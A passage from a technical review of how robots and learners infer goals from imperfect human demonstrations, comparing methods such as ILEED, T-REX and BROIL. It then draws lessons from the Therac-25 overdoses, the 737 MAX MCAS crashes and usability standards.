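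*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced this all-or-nothing test with a measure of distance between reward functions, and concluded that very mild errors in the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance. Suppose a person values A at 0.01 more than B and the learner infers the reverse. The squared distance is tiny, but the learner chooses wrongly every time. If the true difference is 1 and the learner infers 100, the squared distance is huge, but the learner still chooses correctly.

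Their measure first rescales reward functions to a common size, so a complete reversal always gets the worst possible score. Rescaling discards information about how much a wrong choice loses, which is only 0.01 in the first case. The pessimistic conclusion of the 2024 paper and the optimistic conclusion of Hong and colleagues are therefore partly about different quantities, neither of which is regret.

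### When a known fault is informative

One study compared perfect planners with several kinds of imperfect planner in small random tasks. Given enough behaviour, every fault except a distorted view of gains and losses was, at some setting, more informative about the planner's goal than perfect planning. Optimism about chance events was the most informative. The study also proved that in some tasks noisy choices reveal the goal completely while perfect choices reveal nothing about it, much as the coffee ordered by mistake was informative in section 5.

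They suggest that designers could train people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating, which would be an unusual form of instructive demonstration. But more informative behaviour doesn't always lead to better results. In their driving task, with one of the two inference methods, the inferred rewards were most accurate when drivers planned three steps ahead. Yet a car that acted on the rewards inferred from those drivers earned 94% of the possible return, compared with 98% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 86% for seven.

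All these gains depend on the learner having the right model of the fault. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't infer that model from the same behaviour it uses to learn the goal without a further assumption.

### What several demonstrators add

If the temporary worker uses the near bin and five colleagues use the far one, it is tempting to conclude that he can't reach it. The conclusion needs more than a shared goal. The impossibility proof applies to each person separately, so for any goal whatever, each of the six has some planner that turns it into what he or she did. The learner also has to assume some competence, but with several people the assumption can be weaker:

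- all the demonstrators have the same reward function, and
- in every situation, the option they choose most often as a group is the best one.

Their pooled choices then meet Skalse and Abate's condition for the noisy-choice model, as long as someone occasionally takes each of the other options. With enough data, the learner will find the best behaviour without knowing who is skilled. Suppose three people choose the better of two options 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. A learner that watched only the third person would infer the opposite goal, but the three together choose the better option 63% of the time.

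The assumption fails when most people share a fault. The ten players in Hong and colleagues' study crashed too early, and an eleventh who did the same would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

Differences between the choices of people who share a goal can also show who is more skilled. Under the noisy-choice formula, the log of the odds that someone takes the preferred option is β times the difference in value. If one person takes it 73% of the time, that product is 1, which could mean a β of 1 and a difference of 1, or a β of 5 and a difference of 0.2. If a second person with the same goal takes it 95% of the time, the product is 2.9, so the second person is about three times as reliable. The learner still can't separate either person's β from the strength of the preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 result (section 5) by assuming that β is known.

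This gives the learner a way to check its assumptions. If people share a goal and each has a single β, the ratio between two people's log-odds must be the same for every choice. Consider three people carrying coffee:

| | Avoids spilling | Keeps the cup upright |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled user | 95% | 95% |
| Novice who slips equally often at both | 73% | 73% |
| Novice who struggles only with tilt | 95% | 50% |

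The novice in the middle row fits the assumption, with about a third of the skilled user's β. The novice in the last row doesn't fit it. She either has no control over the tilt or doesn't care about it. If the learner assumes that everyone shares a goal, the only possible explanation is that she lacks control. If it allows goals to differ, both explanations are possible, and no number of additional cups from the skilled user will show which is correct.

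When people do share a goal, the learner needs to allow for each person's ability. Suppose the skilled user demonstrates five upright cups and the joystick user five tilted ones, with the rewards, even odds and β of 3 from section 4. If the learner knows that the joystick user can't hold the cup upright, it becomes 97% sure that uprightness matters. If it assumes that both could do anything, the ten cups reduce that probability to about 0.02%. (Section 8 covers methods that estimate ability from the demonstrations.)

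A weak demonstrator can sometimes add information that an expert's demonstration lacks. In a variant of the office example, people can make ten paperclips, ten staples or six of each, and θ is again the weight on paperclips. An expert who makes six of each shows that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A novice then makes ten paperclips, and the designer knows that the novice never falls more than 1 short of the best reward. Ten paperclips are worth 10θ and six of each are worth 6, so θ must be at least 0.5. Together, the two demonstrations put θ between 0.5 and 0.6, which is half the range the expert's gave alone. But if the designer is wrong about the novice's limit and the novice fell 1.5 short, θ is 0.45 and the learner has ruled out the true value.

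Differences in goals are especially hard to detect in brief records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare such records to opinion polls that question a new sample each time. If a candidate gains two points, perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, if one nursery worker is watering plants while another is repotting them, they may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Following each worker for a whole day could reveal the plan, but a hundred more brief records of other workers might not.

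## Methods that allow for each demonstrator's skill

In section 7, a learner programmed with the fact that the joystick user couldn't hold a cup upright assigned 97% probability to the right goal, while one programmed as if she could do anything assigned it almost none. Designers seldom know a demonstrator's limits in advance. Some methods therefore estimate skill from the demonstrations, and others limit the harm from poor demonstrations without estimating skill. Nearly all of them give some people's behaviour less influence. This helps when everyone wants the same thing and some people can't demonstrate it. But if novices want something different, reducing their influence can discard their wishes along with their mistakes.

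### Inferring goal and skill together

One approach is to estimate a demonstrator's skill along with their goal. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own goal, and measure it with the randomness setting of a noisy-choice model. Their learner gives each pair of candidate goal and skill level a starting probability, then uses Bayes' rule to update that probability according to how well the pair predicts the person's behaviour.

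Suppose a person values A or B at 1 more than the other, and her β is either 0.5 or 3. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations. She then chooses A eight times and B twice:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 66% | 31% |
| Prefers B | 3% | under 0.1% |

Summing the rows and columns gives a 97% probability that she prefers A and a 69% probability that she is the less reliable kind of person. If the learner had assumed a β of 3 from the start, it would have calculated odds of about 66 million to one that she prefers A.

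The example works because the difference in value is fixed at 1. Otherwise, as section 7 explained, the learner couldn't separate skill from strength of preference. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues similarly fix the scale by making the weights in every candidate goal add up to 1, so a person who cares only mildly about everything will look unskilled.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people who steered a robot across a floor plan with preferred roads and areas to avoid. After five trips, the learner usually identified correctly whether skill was low, medium or high, but its estimate of preferences took about 15 trips to settle. Its regret was about a hundredth of that of a learner with a fixed, wrong skill level. This comparison favors the method because they deliberately took the wrong level from a different skill group. When the true goal and skill level weren't among the candidates,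 regret was about six times as high. Searching a continuous range of goals worked better than using the list of candidates in such cases, but took about four times as long.

The researchers also applied the method to six real users. Each had drawn up rules for a simulated warehouse, including areas the robot must not enter, and then steered the robot through it once. Five of them show what can go wrong:

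| User | Steps | Moves against a road's direction | Entries into restricted areas | Inferred randomness | Inferred weight on avoiding restricted areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 148 | 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 02 | 130 | 15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 07 | 132 | 15 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 05 | 168 | 36 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 08 | 176 | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Users 02 and 07 drove almost equally well, but the learner estimated that 07 was much less skilled. It could not determine whether 07 was a skilled driver who didn't care about roads or an unskilled one who didn't care about restricted areas.

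The results for users 05 and 08 are more worrying. The learner gave them the lowest skill ratings and inferred that they gave no weight to areas they had themselves put off limits, even though user 08 never entered one. The best routes the researchers computed for the inferred goals were much shorter than the users' own and stayed out of the restricted areas. But with a weight of zero, nothing would keep the robot out of a restricted area if the shortest route through another warehouse crossed it. One drive per person is very little evidence, and the method needed many more in simulation. Even so, allowing for low skill did not enable the learner to recover these users' stated preferences.

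### One policy and many skill estimates

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, pool everyone's demonstrations to learn a single policy. Their method, ILEED, needs to know which demonstrations came from the same person, but not who is skilled. It assumes that each person mixes the best policy with random choice:

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

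Expertise, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and can vary by situation. ILEED describes each situation by the skills it calls for and each person by their aptitude for those skills. It multiplies the two for each skill, adds the results and converts the total to ρ. For continuous movements, lower expertise means a wider scatter around the right movement.

ILEED adjusts the policy and the expertise estimates together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. People who often agree with the policy get a higher ρ, which gives their actions more influence on it. On robomimic's Square task, the success rates were:

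| Operators | Plain copying | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 39% | 47% |
| Two okay | 45% | 53% |
| Two better | 66% | 73% |
| Worse and okay | 55% | 59% |
| Worse and better | 73% | 77% |
| Okay and better | 74% | 77% |
| All six | 78% | 78% |

With all six operators, ILEED only tied, although Beliaev and colleagues claim an improvement for every combination. It gained about 7 points when both operators had the same label, 4 when the labels differed, and nothing on the most varied set. That pattern is odd for a method that separates skilled from unskilled people, but it may be due to chance because each figure is an average of only three training runs.

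Another explanation is that ILEED mainly removes errors that everyone makes. In a simulated game with moving obstacles, all ten demonstrators were equally skilled, each following a trained policy 99% of the time. Copying them scored 0.63, while ILEED scored 0.94.

ILEED's skill estimates ranked groups of chess players in the right order. Beliaev and colleagues divided players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their endgames. Its estimates rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

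Letting expertise vary by situation did not improve ILEED's results in the tests with human data. It did help in a simulation where each of three demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random on the others. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three were good at every task, ILEED scored slightly lower than they did (0.89 against 0.94).

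The model can also count sensible variety as lack of skill. Suppose everyone in the nursery puts 70% of the plants in the near bin and 30% in the far one, for reasons that the recordings don't show. ILEED could fit the recordings in two ways. Either a 70–30 split is right and everyone is an expert, or the near bin is always right and everyone's expertise is 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can find the right policy, but only if it is given the skills that each situation calls for and those skills overlap between situations in a suitable way.

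The model cannot accurately describe someone with a different goal. If five workers always use the near bin and a sixth always uses the far one, the best fit gives the sixth an expertise of zero, so her behaviour counts as random and has no effect on the policy. A designer could check for this by looking for people with low estimated expertise but very regular behaviour, who may be skilled at something else. A person choosing at random would put 20 out of 20 plants in the far bin only about once in a million times.

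### When most of the behaviour is poor

A novice's mistakes are rarely random, and Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop that assumption. They assume instead that all demonstrators draw on the same two patterns of behaviour, one good and one poor, in different proportions. A person's expertise is the share of their actions that come from the good pattern. The method estimates it as follows:

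1. Start with a random guess at each person's expertise.
2. Train a network to identify who produced each action, and use the current expertise estimates to convert its answers into a score for how likely the action is to be good.
3. Set each person's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and start again with new guesses if everyone ends up with nearly the same expertise.
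5. Ask an expert about a few actions, and reverse all the labels if good and poor are the wrong way round.

Knowing who demonstrated an action is informative because skilled people produce more of the good pattern. Suppose one person's expertise is 0.9, another's is 0.1, and both recorded the same number of actions. An action found only in the good pattern then has a 90% chance of having come from the first person. The robot then practises the task with the scores as its reward, and the method keeps refining them.

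Pan and colleagues tested this with six simulated demonstrators controlling simulated bodies. In one test their expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15. These are the average rewards, with the best of five competing methods (ILEED among them) for comparison:

| Body | Best competitor, 0.1–0.9 | New method, 0.1–0.9 | Best competitor, 0.05–0.15 | New method, 0.05–0.15 |
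|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,744 | 6,085 | 1,473 | 5,932 |
| Cheetah | 4,336 | 8,751 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 116 | 305 | 49 | 195 |
| Walker | 1,187 | 3,959 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

In the first test, the new method also did about as well as a method that received only the good actions. The second test was harder because the demonstrators had similar expertise. Before practice, only 43% to 79% of the actions the new method labelled good were good. Its estimates of expertise were off by 0.03 to 0.13, while the true values ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15. Practice raised the share of correct "good" labels to between 88% and almost 100%.

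These results are impressive, but the data fit the method's assumption exactly. The good actions came from a fully trained program and the poor ones from an earlier version of it. Human novices have many faults, which may differ from person to person. A robot in someone's home may also be unable to practise safely.

Step 5 is necessary because the data would look the same if the labels "good" and "poor" were swapped, as with the reversed explanations in section 7. Pan and colleagues used five questions and found that one worked about as well. But if the two patterns reflect different goals, such as the near bin and the far bin, relying on the expert's answer means counting one group's preference as error.

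### Ranking demonstrations and going beyond the best

A learner can get more from poor demonstrations if it knows which are worse. Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced two methods based on this idea in 2019. In T-REX, a person ranks the demonstrations, and the learner looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to those with higher ranks, using a form of the noisy-choice model:

P(first ranks above second) = e^(first total) / (e^(first total) + e^(second total))

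The robot then looks for the behaviour that scores highest under this reward function, which may be better than any it has seen. Suppose the joystick user carries three cups, tilted by 40, 30 and 20 degrees, and ranks the less tilted ones higher. The robot can infer that less tilt is better and aim for an upright cup, which she could never demonstrate. It can then exceed the ceiling described in section 4.

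Extrapolation can also go in the wrong direction. If the three carries took 10, 15 and 20 seconds, the ranking would fit the goal "slower is better" just as well, and a robot that pursued that goal would never deliver the coffee.

D-REX doesn't require a human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that more noise makes the result worse. This assumption is reasonable if the demonstrator's errors are random slips, but not if they are systematic. If the user tilts every cup by 20 degrees, the policy without noise tilts them too, and D-REX ranks its results highest. If noise happened to straighten a cup, D-REX might even rank that result lower.

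Beliaev and colleagues point out that both methods also need the robot to try out behaviour in the real environment or a simulation. Later work has made extrapolation more cautious. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a method that estimates probabilities for many reward functions from a few comparisons between demonstrations. It takes minutes where earlier Bayesian methods would have taken days. It can also detect when a robot has found a way to score well without doing what the person wanted, like the endlessly slow coffee carrier.

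In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) reports experiments with a probability tutor and with health records. Adding poor demonstrations improved the learned policy when they were ranked but made it worse when they were not. His later method spreads a demonstration's rank over its individual decisions and uses failures as examples of what to avoid.

If an engineer ranks the far-bin demonstrations last because they take longer, the learner infers that the far bin is bad. That leaves the worker who wanted the far bin worse off than if they had not demonstrated at all.

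### Discarding the worst demonstrations

Filtering is cruder, but it works with any learner. Sojib and colleagues rank demonstrations by their movement score, described in section 6, and discard the worst. Scoring a dataset takes about 10 seconds, compared with five or six hours for two competing methods. Across their eight simulated tests, discarding half the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 58% to 74%. Selecting demonstrations by human quality labels gave 72%, and the competing methods gave 71% and 53%.

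The score measures only the path of the robot's hand, so a smooth demonstration passes the filter even if it fails the task. Sojib and colleagues accept this possibility but expect erratic trial and error to do more damage in novices' demonstrations. The best filter also varied between people. Five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave. One participant's robot succeeded 15% of the time with this filter and 35% with a competing one, while another's succeeded 40% of the time with this filter and 15% with the other.

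Filtering a pooled dataset can remove a person entirely. On robomimic, a filter that discards the half of the demonstrations with the lowest quality labels deletes everything from the two inexperienced operators and half of the middle group's demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues report that the demonstrations left after such a filter have an average quality of 2.67, where "worse" counts as 1 and "better" as 3. Filtering the lay users' Can demonstrations by their own score also gave an average of 2.67, so it must have discarded practically everything labeled "worse".

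If all that matters is getting the can into the bin, the loss is small. But if some of these people moved slowly because they wanted a robot that moves slowly around them, their demonstrations would be discarded first, because the score penalises long ones.

The study with older adults avoided this problem. Sojib and colleagues filtered each participant's demonstrations separately, keeping 60% of them, and trained a separate robot for each participant. A designer who has to pool demonstrations can still filter each person's separately. This keeps some poor demonstrations, but everyone remains represented in the data.

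### Letting errors cancel out

A learner with enough imperfect demonstrators may not need to know which ones are skilled. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on records of online chess games. They limited each network's data to games by players below a certain rating and left out the ratings themselves. They trained each network only to continue the record of a game.

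A setting called temperature controls how such a network picks its move. At a temperature of 1, it makes each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it nearly always makes the move the players made most often, which amounts to a majority vote. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

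Temperature matters in the example from section 7, where three people chose the better of two options 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. A learner that copies the mixture chooses the better option 63% of the time, which is worse than the best person, while one that always takes the most common choice is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every demonstrator contributes equally to every situation, copying the mixture can never beat the best demonstrator. Taking the most common choice can do so, either because one person errs at random or because several people are each good in different situations and choose at random elsewhere.

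Voting amplifies any error that most demonstrators share. If 60% of drivers brake too late, a policy that copies the mixture of drivers brakes too late 60% of the time, and a policy that follows the majority vote does so every time.

The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues connect this with variety in the data, which they found necessary for voting to help. One possible reason is that stronger players make fewer individual blunders for voting to cancel out, so more of their remaining errors are shared.

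Voting also works better for tasks with separate options than for tasks with continuous movements. If half of the demonstrators steer left around a chair and half steer right, averaging their directions would steer the robot into the chair.

In chess, nearly everyone wants to win, so a vote on moves mostly discards mistakes. When goals differ, the vote also discards the minority's goal. If five workers use the near bin and one uses the far bin, a policy that copies the mixture uses the far bin for one plant in six, but a policy that follows the majority never uses it. Lowering the temperature removes both unusual mistakes and unusual preferences.

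### Hedging when the goal is uncertain

If a learner can't tell whether a person lacks skill or has a different goal, it can choose behaviour that is acceptable either way. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) developed such a method, known as BROIL, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and then solves:

choose the policy with the highest value of: λ × average return + (1 − λ) × average return over the worst tail

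Return is the total reward that a policy earns. The worst tail is the set of reward functions under which the policy does worst, which together have a fixed probability, such as 5%. When λ is 1, the robot maximises the average return, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method, and when λ is 0, it considers only the worst tail.

Suppose a robot can carry a cup either quickly but tilted or slowly and upright. The slow way is worth 0.8 whether or not the user minds the tilt. The quick way is worth 1 if she doesn't mind and −2 if she does, and the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that she does. The quick way has the higher average, at 0.85, but the worst 5% of its outcomes are worth −2. The robot will carry the cup slowly unless λ is above about 0.98.

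Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small simulated problems. In the first, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts, and neglecting them was usually inexpensive but occasionally very expensive. With a λ of 1, the policy never replaced a part, and with a λ of 0, it always replaced the oldest ones. In the second problem, one demonstration suggested that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. BROIL gave better combinations of average and tail return than two earlier methods. The researchers calculated these returns from the learner's own beliefs about the reward, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when those beliefs are wrong.

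This matters for novices because BROIL doesn't correct for bad demonstrations. In section 4, a learner that assumed the joystick user could do anything put the probability that she minded the tilt below 0.1% after seeing three tilted cups. At that probability, the quick way still averages about 0.94 over its worst 5% of cases, so even the most cautious robot will tilt the cup.

The learner can avoid this mistake by keeping some doubt about her skill. If it starts by allowing just a 1% chance that she can't hold a cup upright, then after seeing three tilted cups it puts the probability that she minds the tilt at about 7% instead of 0.1%. The two ways of carrying the cup then have almost the same average return, about 0.8, but the quick way returns −2 in the worst 5% of cases. Putting even a little weight on those cases therefore makes the robot carry the cup upright. BROIL can use any probabilities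 over goals, so a designer could give it those from Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' joint inference, though their model of skill would have to include limited control as well as random error.

A second version of BROIL compares each policy with what the demonstrations would earn. With a skilled demonstrator, this makes the robot more likely to avoid things the demonstrator avoided. But the joystick user's own cups were tilted, so the quick way matches her performance under either goal and seems to carry no risk. At a 5% chance that she minds tilting, this version will tilt the cup at every value of λ.

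*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the idea to continuous movements and to robots that don't know in advance how their actions affect the environment. Brown adds in a 2025 summary that a robot that is too uncertain can ask for more human input. The most useful question for a novice may be what she was trying to do, since she could repeat the same fault in another demonstration.

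### Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

None of these skill estimates measures good faith. Sojib and colleagues explicitly exclude coordinated attempts to fool the learner and address only honest errors. The share of bad data that a method can tolerate depends on how much honest people agree. If they choose the right one of two options nine times in ten, a vote fails once people who always choose the wrong one supply more than 44% of the choices. If honest people choose the best of many options only 40% of the time, and the option the misleading group always chooses 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 23%. Pan and colleagues' method coped with 90% poor actions, but those came from a weaker program that was not designed to deceive. Someone who wants to mislead can demonstrate perfectly in ordinary situations, earn a high skill estimate and then show the wrong behaviour in the one situation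 that matters. The high estimate gives that demonstration more influence than an honest novice's correct one. Designers therefore need separate safeguards, such as limiting how much any one person can change the policy and having someone else check rare but dangerous situations.

### Less evidence or fewer votes

Whether discounting low-skill users discards their preferences depends on whose goal the learner is inferring. If it is a novice's own goal, a low β means only that each of her choices carries less evidence, so the learner can still infer the goal from more choices. With a β of 3 and a difference in value of 1, one choice makes the learner 95% sure of a person's goal. With a β of 0.5, the learner needs six more choices for one option than for the other to be as sure, which takes a novice about 25 choices on average.

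If the learner infers one goal for everybody, the same numbers act as voting weights. A skilled user who chooses A once cancels out six novices who each choose B once. This is sensible if they all want the same thing, but if the novices really prefer B, the learner is giving six people's wishes the same weight as one person's. This problem is most likely when skill and preferences are correlated, for example if older users find the controls harder and also want the robot to move more slowly.

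Islam's dissertation offers a partial solution by grouping demonstrations by goal, then learning a policy for each group. Demonstrators with a less common goal then get their own policy instead of a low weight in everyone else's. With 53 demonstrations from students choosing how to work through problems in a probability tutor, this method predicted students' choices better than methods that assumed a single goal.

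But grouping can lead to the opposite mistake. Several novices who can't reach the far bin will look like a group that prefers the near one, and better predictions don't show which explanation is right, for the reasons given in section 3. A designer can check by giving each group a task with a known goal, as in section 7. If people in the near-bin group can't reach the far bin, the designer should ask them which bin they want before the robot treats the near one as their goal.

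## What safety-critical design says about operators

A learner goes wrong when people behave differently from its demonstrator model, and designers of radiation machines and airliners have a long record of similar failures. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would depart from the expert assumption, they cited the failure of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation.

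*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits, regulators' files and letters to reconstruct how six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people exposed to it.

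### A practised operator in Tyler, Texas

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. If the machine fired the high-current beam with the turntable in the electron position, there was no target or filter to protect the patient.

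The operator at the East Texas Cancer Center had held her job for some time and typed prescriptions quickly. Most treatments used X-rays, so she was used to typing "x" for the mode. On 21 March 1986 she typed it for a man who needed electrons, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Leveson and Turner explain what the software did, based on AECL's description:

1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, one part of the program recorded that the prescription was complete.
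2. A second part read the mode, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The program should have checked for corrections throughout those eight seconds. Because of a misplaced instruction, it stopped checking after the first of several short delays.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over. The screen now showed the correct mode.
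5. A third part of the program read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and the software apparently had no check that the two matched.

The screen showed "beam ready", so the operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused. The prescription was for 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. The patient died of complications five months later. On 11 April she made the same quick correction for a second man, who died three weeks after his treatment.

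The hospital's machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the fault harmed anyone. After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and found that it depended on how fast she edited. He had to practise before he could type quickly enough to trigger it at will. An AECL engineer could reproduce it only after the physicist told him that he had to be quick. The operator had a task skill that the people testing the machine lacked.

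Beginners triggered the same fault in a different way on an older model, the Therac-20, which shared some of the software. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class started, then caused no trouble for months. The centre's physicist traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. The fault was only a nuisance there, because separate circuits in the Therac-20 prevented the beam from turning on. A test with competent but unhurried operators could therefore have missed a fault that both practised operators and beginners triggered.

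### The missing hardware and the next bug

AECL had left those circuits out of the Therac-25. It also replaced many of the older machine's mechanical interlocks, which physically block operation in an unsafe state, with software checks. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

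Other choices made the operator's response more likely. Operators had complained that entering a prescription took too long, so AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key. The error messages were cryptic, and the operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator testified that malfunctions seldom involved patient safety, and that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Given her experience, pressing the key to proceed was reasonable.

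Leveson and Turner argue that blaming human error explains very little, because almost any accident can be put down to it. Even when a part wears out, someone could have replaced it sooner. They think that blaming a software error is nearly as useless, since it implies that designers must either write perfect software or do without software. Instead, they list several contributing factors:

- AECL had no procedure for following up every report of an accident.
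- It had too much confidence in the software and removed the hardware interlocks.
- Its software engineering was probably below an acceptable standard.
- Its risk assessments were unrealistic, and it relied on them too much.

They consider the user interface a side issue, although they accept that some of its conveniences came at the expense of safety.

Later events support them. In April 1986, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger. On 17 January 1987, a man in Yakima, Washington, who was prescribed 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. A different fault caused this overdose. The program checked the turntable only when a certain counter was not zero, but the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. The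 operator gave the "set" command at that moment, so the program skipped the check. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose.

Disabling the up-arrow key did not fix this second fault. An AECL manager said that changes the company had planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. They included a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. The final repairs included this circuit and a hardware interlock on the turntable. Such protections can stop an accident even when nobody knows about the fault that would cause it.

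Designers have not fully learned the lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that designers still use.

### Pilots who did not respond as Boeing assumed

AECL's safety analysis left out software errors. Boeing analysed how pilots would respond to a failure of its 737 MAX, but its tests omitted much of what pilots would face. A system called MCAS pushed the airliner's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

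The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), lists four assumptions that Boeing used, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
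- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures that they had memorised.

Like a demonstrator model, these assumptions predict what a person will do in a given situation. Boeing used them to rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

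Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the aircraft's tail as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off. In real flight, the same faulty reading would also shake the captain's control column and trigger warnings that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots in the simulator therefore had only one problem to diagnose and no competing alarms.

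On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew countered every push until the last few, which they countered only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to a crash that killed 157 people. That crew apparently did turn off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the nose was already trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Judging by the flight data, they had turned the trim back on by about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

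A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault. The captain turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for good. They landed safely. All three crews were professionals, yet they responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. A designer who treats "trained pilots" as one user group still has to expect different responses from them.

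The NTSB left judgment of the pilots' actions to the countries investigating the crashes. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two were for new safety assessments, one for the 737 MAX and one for other airliners, wherever a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. These assessments were to consider every alert that pilots might face at once, and lead to changes in design, procedures or training where necessary. A third recommendation was to inform regulators abroad. The other four were to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots and clearer displays of what has failed, and then to require both. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, on how the crews' actions differed from the assumptions used to certify the aircraft.

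### Rules that designers follow

Three documents set rules for concerns like these. IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, is the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, covers similar topics for manufacturers seeking approval in the United States. Article 9 of the EU AI Act sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems must manage risk.

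IEC 62366-1 treats users as separate groups if they differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device, such as age or expertise. The FDA recommends including at least 15 participants from each distinct group in the final test of a device. Participants should not be the manufacturer's employees, and any training they receive should resemble what real users will get. The FDA also recommends testing under realistic conditions, which Boeing's simulator tests lacked.

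The figure of 15 participants applies to each group because splitting 15 people among several groups makes a test more likely to miss a mistake that only one group makes. Suppose one novice in ten makes a certain dangerous mistake and nobody else does. A test with 15 novices has a 79% chance of revealing it. If the 15 participants come from four groups and only four of them are novices, the chance is 34%. Even a test with 15 novices will miss the mistake about one time in five, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires 29.

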